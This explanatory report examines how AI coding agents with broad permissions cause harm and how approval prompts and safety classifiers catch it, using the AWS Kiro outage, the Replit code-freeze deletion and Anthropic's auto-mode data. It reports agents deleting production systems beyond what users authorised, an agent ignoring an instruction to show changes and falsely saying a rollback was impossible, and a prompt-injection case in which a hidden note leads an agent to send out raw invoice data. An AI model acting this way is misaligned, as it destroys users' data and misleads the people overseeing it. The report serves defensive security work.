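A shared agent can expose data even when everyone behaves properly. Wing Security's article in The Hacker News describes a company of about 1,000 people whose marketing department uses one agent, with broad access, to analyse customer behaviour. A new hire with deliberately limited permissions asks it to analyse churn, the rate at which customers leave. Its answer includes detailed data about specific customers that he could not have opened himself. The article doesn't name the company, so the example is better read as an illustration than as a documented case.

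The agent is again a confused deputy, but nobody has deceived it. The new hire asked a normal question and the agent did what the company had built it to do, so a filter for hidden instructions would find nothing. The company needs to check the new hire's permissions before the agent retrieves the data. The database can't do this check while requests identify only the agent's account.

Sharing an agent that runs under one person's login can be riskier. *ASI03*, a guide on a personal website, describes a hypothetical customer service manager who may read customer records but not change them. She asks a question of an agent that runs under a developer's credentials, which let it both read and change the records. If she words her request carelessly, the agent could alter records she has no right to edit.

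### How OWASP's classification compares

OWASP (2025), an open community that publishes security guidance, lists ten main risks in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The list reflects the expert judgement of more than 100 contributors rather than a count of incidents. One entry, Identity and Privilege Abuse, covers many of the same problems.

Security companies have summarized that entry. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* includes agents that inherit privileges without limit and cases where one agent makes another its confused deputy. Zealynx's *OWASP ASI03 Explained* adds agents that share an identity across users, as the agent that answered the new hire did. The domain token at PocketOS also fits the entry, because it carried far more privilege than its purpose required. However, Zealynx describes the entry as covering attacks, and neither the new hire nor PocketOS's agent was attacking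 anyone.

In Palo Alto Networks' summary, a separate entry, Tool Misuse and Exploitation, covers agents that use legitimate tools in unsafe or unintended ways. The PocketOS deletion belongs under both entries, since the agent used a token with too much access and also chose a harmful way to fix a small problem. This supports treating the two failures separately, because an agent whose access is restricted to staging can still destroy staging.

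OWASP's entry also covers two problems outside the four failures. Auth0's *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks* mentions agents that keep credentials from one session to the next, and agents that use a permission after circumstances have changed since the system checked it. Both problems concern how long access lasts, and they give an agent more opportunities for any of the four failures.

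### When the log names only the person

After any of these failures, someone has to find out who did what. If the retailer's agent deletes "orders-a" one night, the provider's log shows only the engineer's name, and the entry would look the same if an intruder had taken control of her laptop.

The investigators will ask her, but if the agent ran dozens of commands while she was reading something else, she may not know the answer. The agent's session history could answer the question if the tool kept one. But it is probably on her laptop, where she or an intruder could have changed it, and somebody has to match its times with the provider's log. Identifying the agent was easy at PocketOS because Crane knew his agent had been running and could question it. The request that he and Abdelwahab both published contains a token and an operation, but nothing that identifies an agent.

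Without a record of whether the person or the agent took an action, a company can easily blame the wrong one. An engineer may have to answer for a deletion that her agent made without her asking. An employee who destroys something on purpose can also claim that the agent did it.

Sharing credentials also makes it harder to establish how far the damage goes. If investigators suspect that a malicious bug report misled the agent, they need to know everything else it did that night. The engineer's own commands are in the same log under the same name, so the investigators have to sort through the entries one by one. They can't safely leave the agent's access in place while they do this, but disabling the credentials also locks out the engineer, who may be the only person awake and able to restore production.

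With a shared agent, the log leaves out the employee instead, so the company can't easily tell that the new hire saw the customer data. In the example of the customer service manager, the log would name the developer, who had nothing to do with the request. If the token named both the person and the agent, investigators could see who was involved, but they would still need to read the conversation to find out whether the person had asked for the deletion.

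## What happens to approval steps that were designed for people?

The retailer's two-person rule covers only the deployment pipeline, so an agent that deletes "orders-a" with a direct command doesn't break the rule. The company could check the approval step afterwards and find it switched on and working.

An approval step can stop working even though nobody has removed it. It works only if people take the expected route, the requester and the reviewer are different people, and the reviewer sees what she is approving. Some approval steps are only stated rules, so they depend on whoever hears the rule choosing to follow it. An agent can break any of these conditions.

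### The route without a check

Companies put approval steps in the pipeline because they expect people to make changes there. AWS's *[DL.CD.4] Automate the entire deployment process* recommends automating every stage of the pipeline, with manual approvals as an option, and says people should have no access to the environments the pipeline deploys to. If a company adopts the pipeline but leaves its engineers with direct access, anyone whose role has broad enough permissions can bypass the approval step.

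The retailer's engineers have direct access for emergencies, but they know they should normally use the pipeline. An agent in the on-call engineer's terminal may try the shortest command that could fix the fault, and that command often bypasses the pipeline.

Google's Zero Touch Prod project tries to close the direct route to production. Every change must be made by automation, checked by software beforehand or made through an emergency mechanism that leaves an audit record. Engineers send their requests to a "safe proxy", a program that checks each request before passing it on, and the production systems refuse calls from anywhere else. Google estimates that this could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages it evaluated. It designed the proxies to guard against human mistakes, but they would stop an agent's direct command in the same way.

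### When the agent counts as its operator

Software that enforces a two-person rule usually compares accounts. If an agent proposes a change under an engineer's login, the software records her as the author and should require a colleague to approve it. If the agent has its own account and the engineer approves the change, the software treats them as two parties, even though she asked for the change and no second person has reviewed it. A rule against self-approval prevents this only if the software links the agent's account to her.

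When the agent runs commands directly, the only approval step may be the agent's own prompt asking the person who started it for permission. She may notice the agent's errors, but if she mistakenly believes that "orders-a" is staging, she will approve the deletion, which is the kind of mistake the two-person rule exists to prevent.

How closely she looks also matters. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* cites a SonarSource survey of 1,100 developers, in which 96% did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly but only 48% always checked it before committing it. SonarSource sells a tool that scans code, and even a fairly careful developer could fail to check "always". Still, plenty of code evidently reaches the next stage without being read by the person operating the agent.

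### Approving a goal

A person who tells an agent to repair staging has approved a goal, and the agent chooses the actions. The tool determines how many of those actions she sees. Kiro, the coding agent that AWS sells and uses, is a useful example because its documentation is fairly detailed.

According to Kiro's *Autopilot*, the default mode lets the agent finish a whole task without asking for approval at each step. In Supervised mode, the agent pauses after each turn in which it edits files, and the user accepts or rejects the edits. Kiro's *Privacy and security* explains that the two modes give the agent the same permissions and differ only in this review.

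Kiro has separate rules for shell commands. It asks before running one unless it matches the user's list of trusted commands, and it checks only the start of the line against that list. So a user who trusts everything beginning with "npm", a common tool for installing JavaScript packages, also trusts a line that begins with an npm command and continues with a deletion. An asterisk by itself on the list matches every command.

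Rejecting an edit afterwards has limits too. Kiro writes edits to disk first and restores the old files if the user rejects them. Restoring files doesn't bring back a cloud environment that a shell command has deleted.

Constant prompts lead to approval fatigue, which gives users a reason to add commands to the trusted list. Kiro's command-line documentation advises users to switch off all prompts only in development or testing, and never in production. A user can follow that advice only if she knows which environments her credentials reach, and the AWS engineer in the next case apparently did not know.

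### The Cost Explorer interruption

On 19 February 2026, the Financial Times reported that AWS's own AI tools had played a part in at least two outages. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays an account of the more serious one from four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December 2025, engineers allowed Kiro, AWS's AI coding tool, to change a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The system was AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on cloud services.

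The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. Changes like this normally needed a second person's approval, but the engineers involved didn't have to get it, so nobody stopped the change.

Deleting and recreating a damaged environment is often quicker than finding out what went wrong in it, and the retailer's runbook prescribes this repair for staging. It becomes a bad choice when customers are using the environment or when the rebuild is slow. Nobody has explained publicly why customers had to wait 13 hours.

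Jacobs reports in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that several employees described a second incident, and that three of them connected it with Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's coding assistants. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the AI resolve an issue without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, blaming user error, specifically a misconfigured role. It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer enquiries. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorization by default before taking any action. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company calling it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved".

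Amazon disputed only where the second incident happened. It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The statement AWS sent The Decoder also mentions safeguards introduced after "these events", though the plural may just be loose drafting.

| Point | The Financial Times's sources | Amazon | Where it stands |
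|---|---|---|---|
| Which service failed | AWS's cost management system, in December 2025 | Cost Explorer, in one region in mainland China | Agreed |
| Kiro's involvement | Engineers let Kiro make changes | AI tools were involved, by coincidence | Agreed that Kiro was in use |
| The engineer's access | The agent had the operator's permissions | The role was broader than expected | Agreed that the access was wide; Amazon calls it a misconfiguration |
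| The deletion | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | Neither confirmed nor denied | Unsettled |
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure | Unsettled |
| Cause | Letting AI tools act without intervention | User error, not AI | Disputed |
| A second event | Involved Amazon Q Developer | Happened outside AWS | Disputed as an AWS event |
| Second approval | Normally required, but not in this case | Mandatory for production access since the event | Unpublished how the engineer's role avoided it |
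| Kiro's session | No log published | No log published | Unpublished |

AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never released it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. This is normal for the company, which publishes about one full post-mortem a year by The Stack's count.

Neither side is neutral. Amazon sells Kiro and, according to Engadget, wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week, so it had good reason to leave the tool's name out of its explanation. The employees were anonymous, and Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* describes engineers who resented the company's push towards Kiro over rival tools. Gizmodo also writes that Kiro normally needs two people's approval. The Decoder describes this as a requirement on the engineers, which fits better with Kiro's documentation, where only the user is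 asked for approval.

That difference weakens one part of Amazon's defence. Even if Kiro had asked for authorization before the deletion, it would have asked the engineer running it, and with her agreement a second person's approval would still have been missing.

### What made the outage possible, and what made it happen

Amazon's main argument is that "the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action". The role allowed the deletion, so a script or an engineer typing by hand would also have succeeded. Railway said much the same about the request that deleted PocketOS's database. Amazon could also have cited its 15-hour outage in October 2025, which took down services such as Snapchat and Venmo. Engadget reports that the company blamed that outage on a bug in its automation software.

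Gizmodo puts the reply most briefly, saying that a person could have made the same mistake but didn't. The role permitted many actions that day, most of them harmless, and if the Financial Times's sources are right, the agent chose the deletion.

Both arguments can be correct, because they answer different questions. Amazon explains why the outage was possible. With a narrower role, the deletion would have failed no matter who attempted it. Its critics are asking what caused the outage, and to answer that we have to consider what an engineer with the same wide role would have done if she had made the repair by hand. She might also have deleted the environment, or she might have noticed that customers were using it.

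To settle what let Kiro run the command, investigators would need the role's permissions on the day, the permissions its owners had meant it to have, and a record of where AWS enforced the second approval. They could then test whether an engineer running the same command under the same role would have needed a colleague's agreement. If not, Amazon is right that the choice of tool made no difference to the access. If the system would have stopped her but let Kiro through, Amazon's argument about "any developer tool" fails. A third possibility, between these two, is that engineers were expected to ask a colleague but no software enforced this. The command would then have succeeded for anyone, but an engineer would have known she was skipping a step.

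The best evidence of the cause would be Kiro's session log, which should show what the engineer requested, which commands Kiro proposed and whether she approved the deletion. If she read the command and agreed to it, "user error" is fairer than Amazon's critics allow. If she asked for a repair and Kiro carried out the deletion without asking her, she had approved only the goal.

Amazon's statement about Kiro's default can't replace that log, because users can change the default and the spokesperson didn't say which settings this engineer used. The statement is also too broad to match Kiro's 2026 documentation, which says that by default the agent asked before running shell commands but edited most files without asking. That documentation dates from after the outage, so it may not describe the version the engineer had.

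Calling an agent's involvement a "coincidence" also implies that the agent did not raise the chance of an outage. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. This would be reassuring if the company had compared how often agents and engineers run destructive commands when they do similar repairs with similar roles, but it has published no such comparison. Counting the outages that involved AI tools wouldn't be an adequate substitute, because if 80% of developers use the tools every week, the tools will be involved in most outages even if they cause none.

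Amazon's question is more useful to a company deciding what to fix first, because an administrator can narrow a role without knowing how an agent reasons. Several engineers who commented on the case took this view, though they were not defending Amazon. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that such access probably needed peer review, "AI or not". Kashif Nazir of Cloudhouse, quoted in LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026), worried less about insecure code than about agents receiving permissions that nobody had thought through. The critics' question matters more when the company is deciding whether a role that has been safe enough for an engineer is also safe enough for her agent.

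### The peer review AWS introduced

After the December interruption, AWS made peer review mandatory for production access. Jacobs reports that AWS also gave staff more training in using its AI tools. Companies often add checks after human mistakes, so these measures are weak evidence against Amazon's claim of simple user error, though The Decoder finds the two hard to reconcile. The new review requirement suggests that an engineer could previously access at least some production systems without a colleague's review, which agrees with the Financial Times's account.

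It is less clear what the colleague now reviews. The Stack points out that AWS didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. "Peer review for production access" could mean that a colleague approves each change or that a colleague agrees to let the engineer in.

Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services* describes a control that requires another authorized employee to approve a request for access. For sufficiently sensitive services, the request must also refer to an ongoing production emergency.

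Suppose AWS had used a rule like this in December. The engineer asks to enter the Cost Explorer environment to fix a fault, and her colleague reasonably agrees. She then starts Kiro. Unless the colleague has noticed that her role grants too many permissions, the deletion still goes through. If each approval covered only one operation, the colleague would be asked to approve the deletion itself. Google partly achieves this by combining approval of access with safe proxies, which can run only a fixed set of commands.

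The team that runs Kiro's servers has taken a different approach with one of its own agents. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms with read-only access to the AWS accounts. In the main example, an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, and the agent posted a diagnosis less than 14 minutes later. The on-call engineer read it, weighed the options and replied with one sentence.

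That sentence could be as vague as an instruction to address the bug, which again approves a goal. But an agent with read-only access can't delete an environment, however it interprets the instruction. The team gives up little by restricting access this way, because 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data. Read-only access would not have suited Kiro's job in December, because an agent that carries out repairs needs to change things. Somarouthu was also writing on Kiro's own blog about a system his team is proud of, and he describes one team's practice, not a policy for all of AWS.

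### The code freeze at Replit

A rule that exists only in a prompt is the weakest of these arrangements. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with the AI agent of Replit, whose customers create software largely by describing what they want. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the system. On 18 July, he posted that the agent had deleted his whole production database during the freeze.

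Lemkin had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". In screenshots described by SFist (2025), the agent wrote that it had ignored this instruction. It was meant to be an approval step, since Lemkin would have seen the proposed deletion and could have refused it. But the agent could reach the production database without showing him anything, so the step worked only if the agent followed it.

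An engineering team can enforce a freeze by having the pipeline reject new releases until the freeze ends. Some teams only announce the freeze and rely on colleagues to comply, which mostly works because a colleague who breaks it will have to explain why. Lemkin also only announced his freeze, but to an agent that was not accountable to anyone.

In Lemkin's screenshots, as reported by Tom's Hardware, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". This is as weak as the confession at PocketOS as evidence of why an agent acted. The deletion itself is better established, because Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data. He said this was "Unacceptable and should never be possible".

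Like Amazon, Masad focused on what the system had allowed, but he treated that as his company's fault and offered Lemkin a refund. According to Fortune (2025), he announced that Replit had begun to separate development databases from production databases automatically, improved its tools for restoring earlier versions and started work on a "planning-only" mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code.

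Separating the databases does the most to prevent a repeat. If an agent in development has no connection to the production database, it can't delete the data there even if it ignores every instruction. Planning-only mode comes closest to the freeze Lemkin wanted, if Replit enforces it by removing the agent's ability to make changes rather than just adding another instruction to the prompt.

Better recovery tools wouldn't have stopped the deletion, but they still matter. Afterward, the agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, was impossible in his case and that it had destroyed every version. He tried it anyway and, according to his posts as reproduced by LatestLY, the rollback worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that was still there.

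## Does asking a person to approve each action work?

Unlike Lemkin's instruction to show him every change, a permission prompt doesn't depend on the agent following it, because the coding tool won't run the command until the user answers. Claude Code originally asked by default before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Codex asks mainly when a command needs to leave its sandbox. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the user can then approve the action once or approve that type of action for the whole session.

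An approval prompt ensures that the user gives an answer, but the quality of that answer depends on what she can see and how closely she is still paying attention.

### What the prompt leaves out

A typical approval prompt shows the command the agent wants to run. To judge it, the user needs to know what the command will do, which system it will affect and whether she asked for that. She often can't work this out from the command alone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and files, gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

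Sometimes a user can't judge a request without knowing what the agent did several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so a user who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

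The same researchers tested how much a fuller prompt helps. Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens. Volunteers who saw only a short description of the action, as in a conventional prompt, approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. The approval rate was 43.3% when the screen also showed the exact details of the action, and 32.5% when it added the user's original restriction and a log of every earlier step. The fourth screen also explained what those steps would lead to in combination. Volunteers who used it approved 24.2%, but the difference from the third screen was small enough to be due to chance.

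With the fuller screen, volunteers refused 14.2% of the harmless requests, compared with 8.3% under the conventional prompt, and the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16. At that speed, a developer who gets 100 prompts a day would spend about 55 minutes answering them.

### How attention wears down

Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's attention when a tool keeps asking her to approve actions, most of them harmless. Reading each command takes effort and almost never changes her answer, while approving it lets the work continue. After enough requests, she may approve a command before she has understood it. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe this at Cursor, the company whose coding tool PocketOS used. Hossain and colleagues cite older research that found people habituate to consent dialogs in the same way.

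Some users get rid of the prompts instead. In 80 of the 290 reports about files, users had let the agent run without asking, some because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that lets some shell commands run unprompted. Many of these rules covered every command that starts a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which an agent can use to do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

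Careful people get approval fatigue too. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, but that may only be because heavy users hear of more incidents and face more prompts.

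### What a 97% approval rate shows

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the company put the figure at 97% and said a rate that high suggests many users click through by reflex.

A high approval rate may mean that bored reviewers are approving requests without checking them, but the rate can't show this by itself. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 5 of them are dangerous. A perfect reviewer approves the other 995, which is 99.5%. Someone who approves 97% refuses 30 requests, and those 30 could include all five dangerous ones or none of them. High approval rates also occur where boredom can't be the cause. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex approved 99.1% of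 the requests it received from the company's own staff.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which shows that people refuse things when they have an opinion. But a user can reject a safe plan because she prefers another design, so the figure is weak evidence of how many commands she should refuse. The rise from 93% to 97% could come from less attention, a better agent or a different mix of users.

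Experienced users seem to supervise agents differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Watching and stepping in can work when a mistake develops slowly, but it wouldn't have saved the PocketOS database, which the agent deleted with a single request.

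Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. An option such as "don't ask again" turns an approval into a standing rule even when the person gave it out of fatigue.

### People and a classifier on the same commands

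To measure how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for its August post. They worked on a coding study in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

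The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to its auto mode classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow or block an action, and it blocked 937, or 89%. These included 800 commands that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 of the commands that the classifier allowed, so 110 got past both.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue within the session can't be the main explanation for the missed commands, because testers let through about five in six even early on. Perhaps they had picked up the habit of approving prompts in other work, didn't understand the commands, or didn't care much about a project that wasn't theirs. In any of these cases, showing people fewer prompts wouldn't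 be enough.

Anthropic published no false alarm rates for this comparison, for people or for the classifier. Catch rates alone are not enough to judge a reviewer, because one who refuses everything catches every dangerous command. The March post does give a false alarm rate for the classifier, which blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. The classifier also missed 9 of 52 real cases (17%) in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be 10% or 30%.

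Applied to 1,000 prompts of which 5 are dangerous, the measured rates give these averages:

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands missed, of 5 | Harmless commands stopped, of 995 |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 2.8 | 83 |
| The same study, prompt that states the consequence | 1.2 | 141 |
| Anthropic's testers, all sessions | 4.3 | Not published |
| The same testers after 50 or more prompts | 4.8 | Not published |
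| Auto mode classifier, same planted commands | 0.6 | Not published |
| Auto mode classifier, real cases at Anthropic | 0.9 | 4 |

The volunteers appear to have done much better than the testers, but half of the requests they saw were unsafe, which would make people wary. If only 5 in 1,000 had been unsafe, the volunteers would probably have missed a larger share of them and refused a smaller share of the harmless requests.

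### What the classifier judges

In the version Anthropic described in March, read-only actions and edits to files inside the project go ahead without reaching the classifier. For most other actions, including shell commands, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't affect its decision. It also doesn't receive the text the agent has read, where an attacker may have hidden instructions.

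The classifier compares the command with more than twenty rules covering destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review on shared systems. It then checks whether the user authorised this particular action. A request to clean up branches doesn't authorise a mass deletion, and the classifier treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not as permission to act.

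When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually tries a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user for approval again. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August. By November, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, except in a configuration for health data.

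Other companies have built similar reviewers. In an internal snapshot from OpenAI, 720 of 10,000 actions needed to leave the sandbox. The automated reviewer denied 7 of them, and 3 ended with a question to the user. Cursor's classifier can open a script before it decides, so it can see the code that a command like "python3 setup.py" would run. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews.

### Anthropic's incident log

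Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. One agent in the log misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the code) from a remote repository. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic blames all three on overeagerness, meaning that the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user intended.

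The company distinguishes this from honest mistakes, such as an agent assuming a shared resource is a test resource. The other two causes it lists are prompt injection and a misaligned model, one that pursues its own goal. In March, the company said it was not seeing misaligned models in practice.

In one example that Anthropic adapted from the log, an agent searched environment variables and configuration files for other tokens after a login error, much as Crane says his did at PocketOS. In another, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and it picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The retailer's agent likewise has to choose between "orders-a" and "orders-b". Auto mode would probably block it from deleting either environment, because the engineer named neither, and the engineer would still have to know which one is staging.

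The August post also describes three actions that the classifier stopped inside Anthropic. In one, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. These cases show that the classifier catches real mistakes, but not how many it misses. When Anthropic examined misses, the classifier had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. In one case, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

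### Objections and other tests

Anthropic tested its own product, with some outside help, and published the results in the post announcing it as the default. Apollo Research, a safety company, supplied synthetic attacks, and the classifier's miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, which tried 720 prompt injection attacks on models running in auto mode. None succeeded, but that is little evidence that the classifier works, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks off.

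Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users had mostly chosen their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

The planted commands were clearly dangerous, which should have helped the testers and makes their failure more striking. But the obvious danger also helped the classifier, which is a problem with the test. A command unrelated to the task is easier to reject than one that goes slightly further than the user meant, and the incident log contains many of the second kind.

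Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independently tested auto mode on commands of that kind. They wrote 128 requests for software operations work in which the user's goal was clear but the target, the possible damage or the level of risk was not. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went beyond the user's authority, partly because many of the actions were edits to project files, which the classifier doesn't check. Among the 160 actions it did evaluate, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. At those rates, it would miss three or four dangerous commands in the thousand prompts and block 317 harmless ones.

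Ji and colleagues say their results don't contradict Anthropic's, because the workload was deliberately hard. They also tested the system in April, before some of Anthropic's improvements, and they didn't test people on the same requests. Still, "repair staging" is much closer to the requests they tested than to a planted command, so a company shouldn't expect the 89% figure to hold for work like the retailer's.

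A classifier may also lack information about a company's systems and rules. When Anthropic launched auto mode, it warned that the classifier might allow a risky action if it lacked context about the user's environment. By default, the classifier treats only the current repository as trusted, and a company has to describe its other systems in the settings. If the retailer forbids rebuilding any environment during a sale, an engineer may have learned this in a meeting, but the classifier can't apply the rule unless someone has written it down where the classifier has access to it.

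Human reviewers would have an advantage if they used what they know. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. They did far better than Anthropic's testers, but they saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and the actions were milder. For example, most participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and they may well have welcomed the call.

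For another group, a model approved 8 actions by itself and passed 10 to the participant, including all 7 that went too far. These participants had fewer prompts to read, but they blocked only 53.9% of the actions that went too far. So when a classifier refers a doubtful command to the user, the user may still approve it.

Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production themselves, even though people in one test missed 86% of clearly dangerous commands. The advice makes more sense if reviewing means more than answering prompts, and the reviewer knows the system, has time to check what the command will affect and sees few enough requests to consider each one carefully. None of these experiments tested people under those conditions.

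## Do agents follow instructions that are out of date?

A person who reviews every command can still approve the wrong one if the agent took it from an outdated document. The retailer's agent got the name "orders-test" from a runbook nobody had updated. Most experiments on this problem use instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, rather than runbooks. Developers keep these files in the code repository to record how to run the tests, where to find things and which conventions new code should follow. A coding agent reads the instruction file at the start of each session, so it reads any outdated line every time until somebody changes it.

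### Three stale lines from real projects

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) recorded what agents did with three outdated instructions from active open-source projects. In pyflow, which analyses Python programs, the instruction gives a command for running a group of tests, but the developers have since moved those tests to another folder. In aghub, a project written in Rust, the steps for adding a component put the new code in a folder that has also moved. In cog, which packages machine-learning models, the instruction names a file that no longer holds the interface it describes, because the interface is now in a different file. Since these moves, the developers had edited the instruction files 2, 4 and 13 times respectively without correcting the outdated lines.

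The researchers planted 22 small bugs that each project's own tests could detect and had Claude Code fix them, with only a bug report as its prompt. They ran every task with the stale line left in place, corrected and removed, keeping the starting code the same. They used two models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, with five to seven repeats, for a total of 732 runs.

| Stale instruction | Runs using the old path, line left stale | Line corrected | Line removed |
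|---|---|---|---|
| Test command (pyflow) | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure for adding a component (aghub) | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of a file (cog) | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The agent could see the line in all three projects, so the difference comes mainly from what the tasks required. A programmer who fixes a bug normally runs the tests afterwards, and in pyflow the file gave a command for this. Sonnet copied that command in full in 35 of its 40 runs.

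In aghub, the result depended on how specific the bug report was. When the report mentioned only a problem with the "agent descriptors", the part of the code that the stale procedure covers, the models went to the old folder in 39 of 40 runs. When the report named the broken function, Haiku mostly searched for the name and used the old folder in only 4 of 20 runs. Sonnet still looked there in 12 of 20, even though the report also gave the function's current location.

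No task in cog needed the file that the outdated line names. The researchers included this case as a contrast, and it shows that an outdated line can be harmless when the tasks don't depend on it. It doesn't show that agents are better at ignoring outdated locations than outdated commands. Each kind of instruction was tested in only one project, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of the project and its tasks.

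The agents rarely said where they had found an old path. They cited the instruction file before using the path in 2 of 133 runs, so a person reading along would have had trouble tracing the mistake to its source.

### A test run with no tests

In one pyflow task, the researchers reversed a condition in the code, which made a test fail. Sonnet found the bug with a search, read the file and fixed it with one edit. It then ran the documented test command to check the fix.

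The command ran pytest, the testing program, on the old folder. That folder no longer existed, so pytest ran no tests and exited with an error. But the agent had sent pytest's output through "tail", a program that shows only the last few lines of a text. When a command chains programs this way, the shell normally reports only whether the last one succeeded. Tail had succeeded, so Claude Code recorded the command as successful.

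The output included a message that no tests had run. Sonnet needed two more attempts before it actually tested the fix. It needed one test command in total when the line was corrected, and two when the line was removed.

In 64 of the 80 pyflow runs with the stale line, at least one command ran no tests, and Claude Code marked none of these commands as an error. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check after the fix tested nothing. Haiku made the problem worse in 16 of the 38 runs in which it used the old path by discarding the error messages. In all of Sonnet's runs and 36 of Haiku's 38, the agent eventually noticed and ran real tests. The other two Haiku runs ended without any real tests.

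Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest safeguards but did not test them. A coding tool could flag paths in an instruction file that don't exist, and an agent could treat "no tests ran" as a failure. The shell also has a setting that makes a chain of commands fail if any command in it fails.

### A small cost in every session

Someone who looked only at the finished work would not have known anything was wrong. Across the three projects, agents fixed the bug in 242 of 244 runs with the stale line, 240 of 244 with the corrected line and 242 of 244 with no line. In four of the pyflow tasks, Sonnet's fix was identical in all 15 runs.

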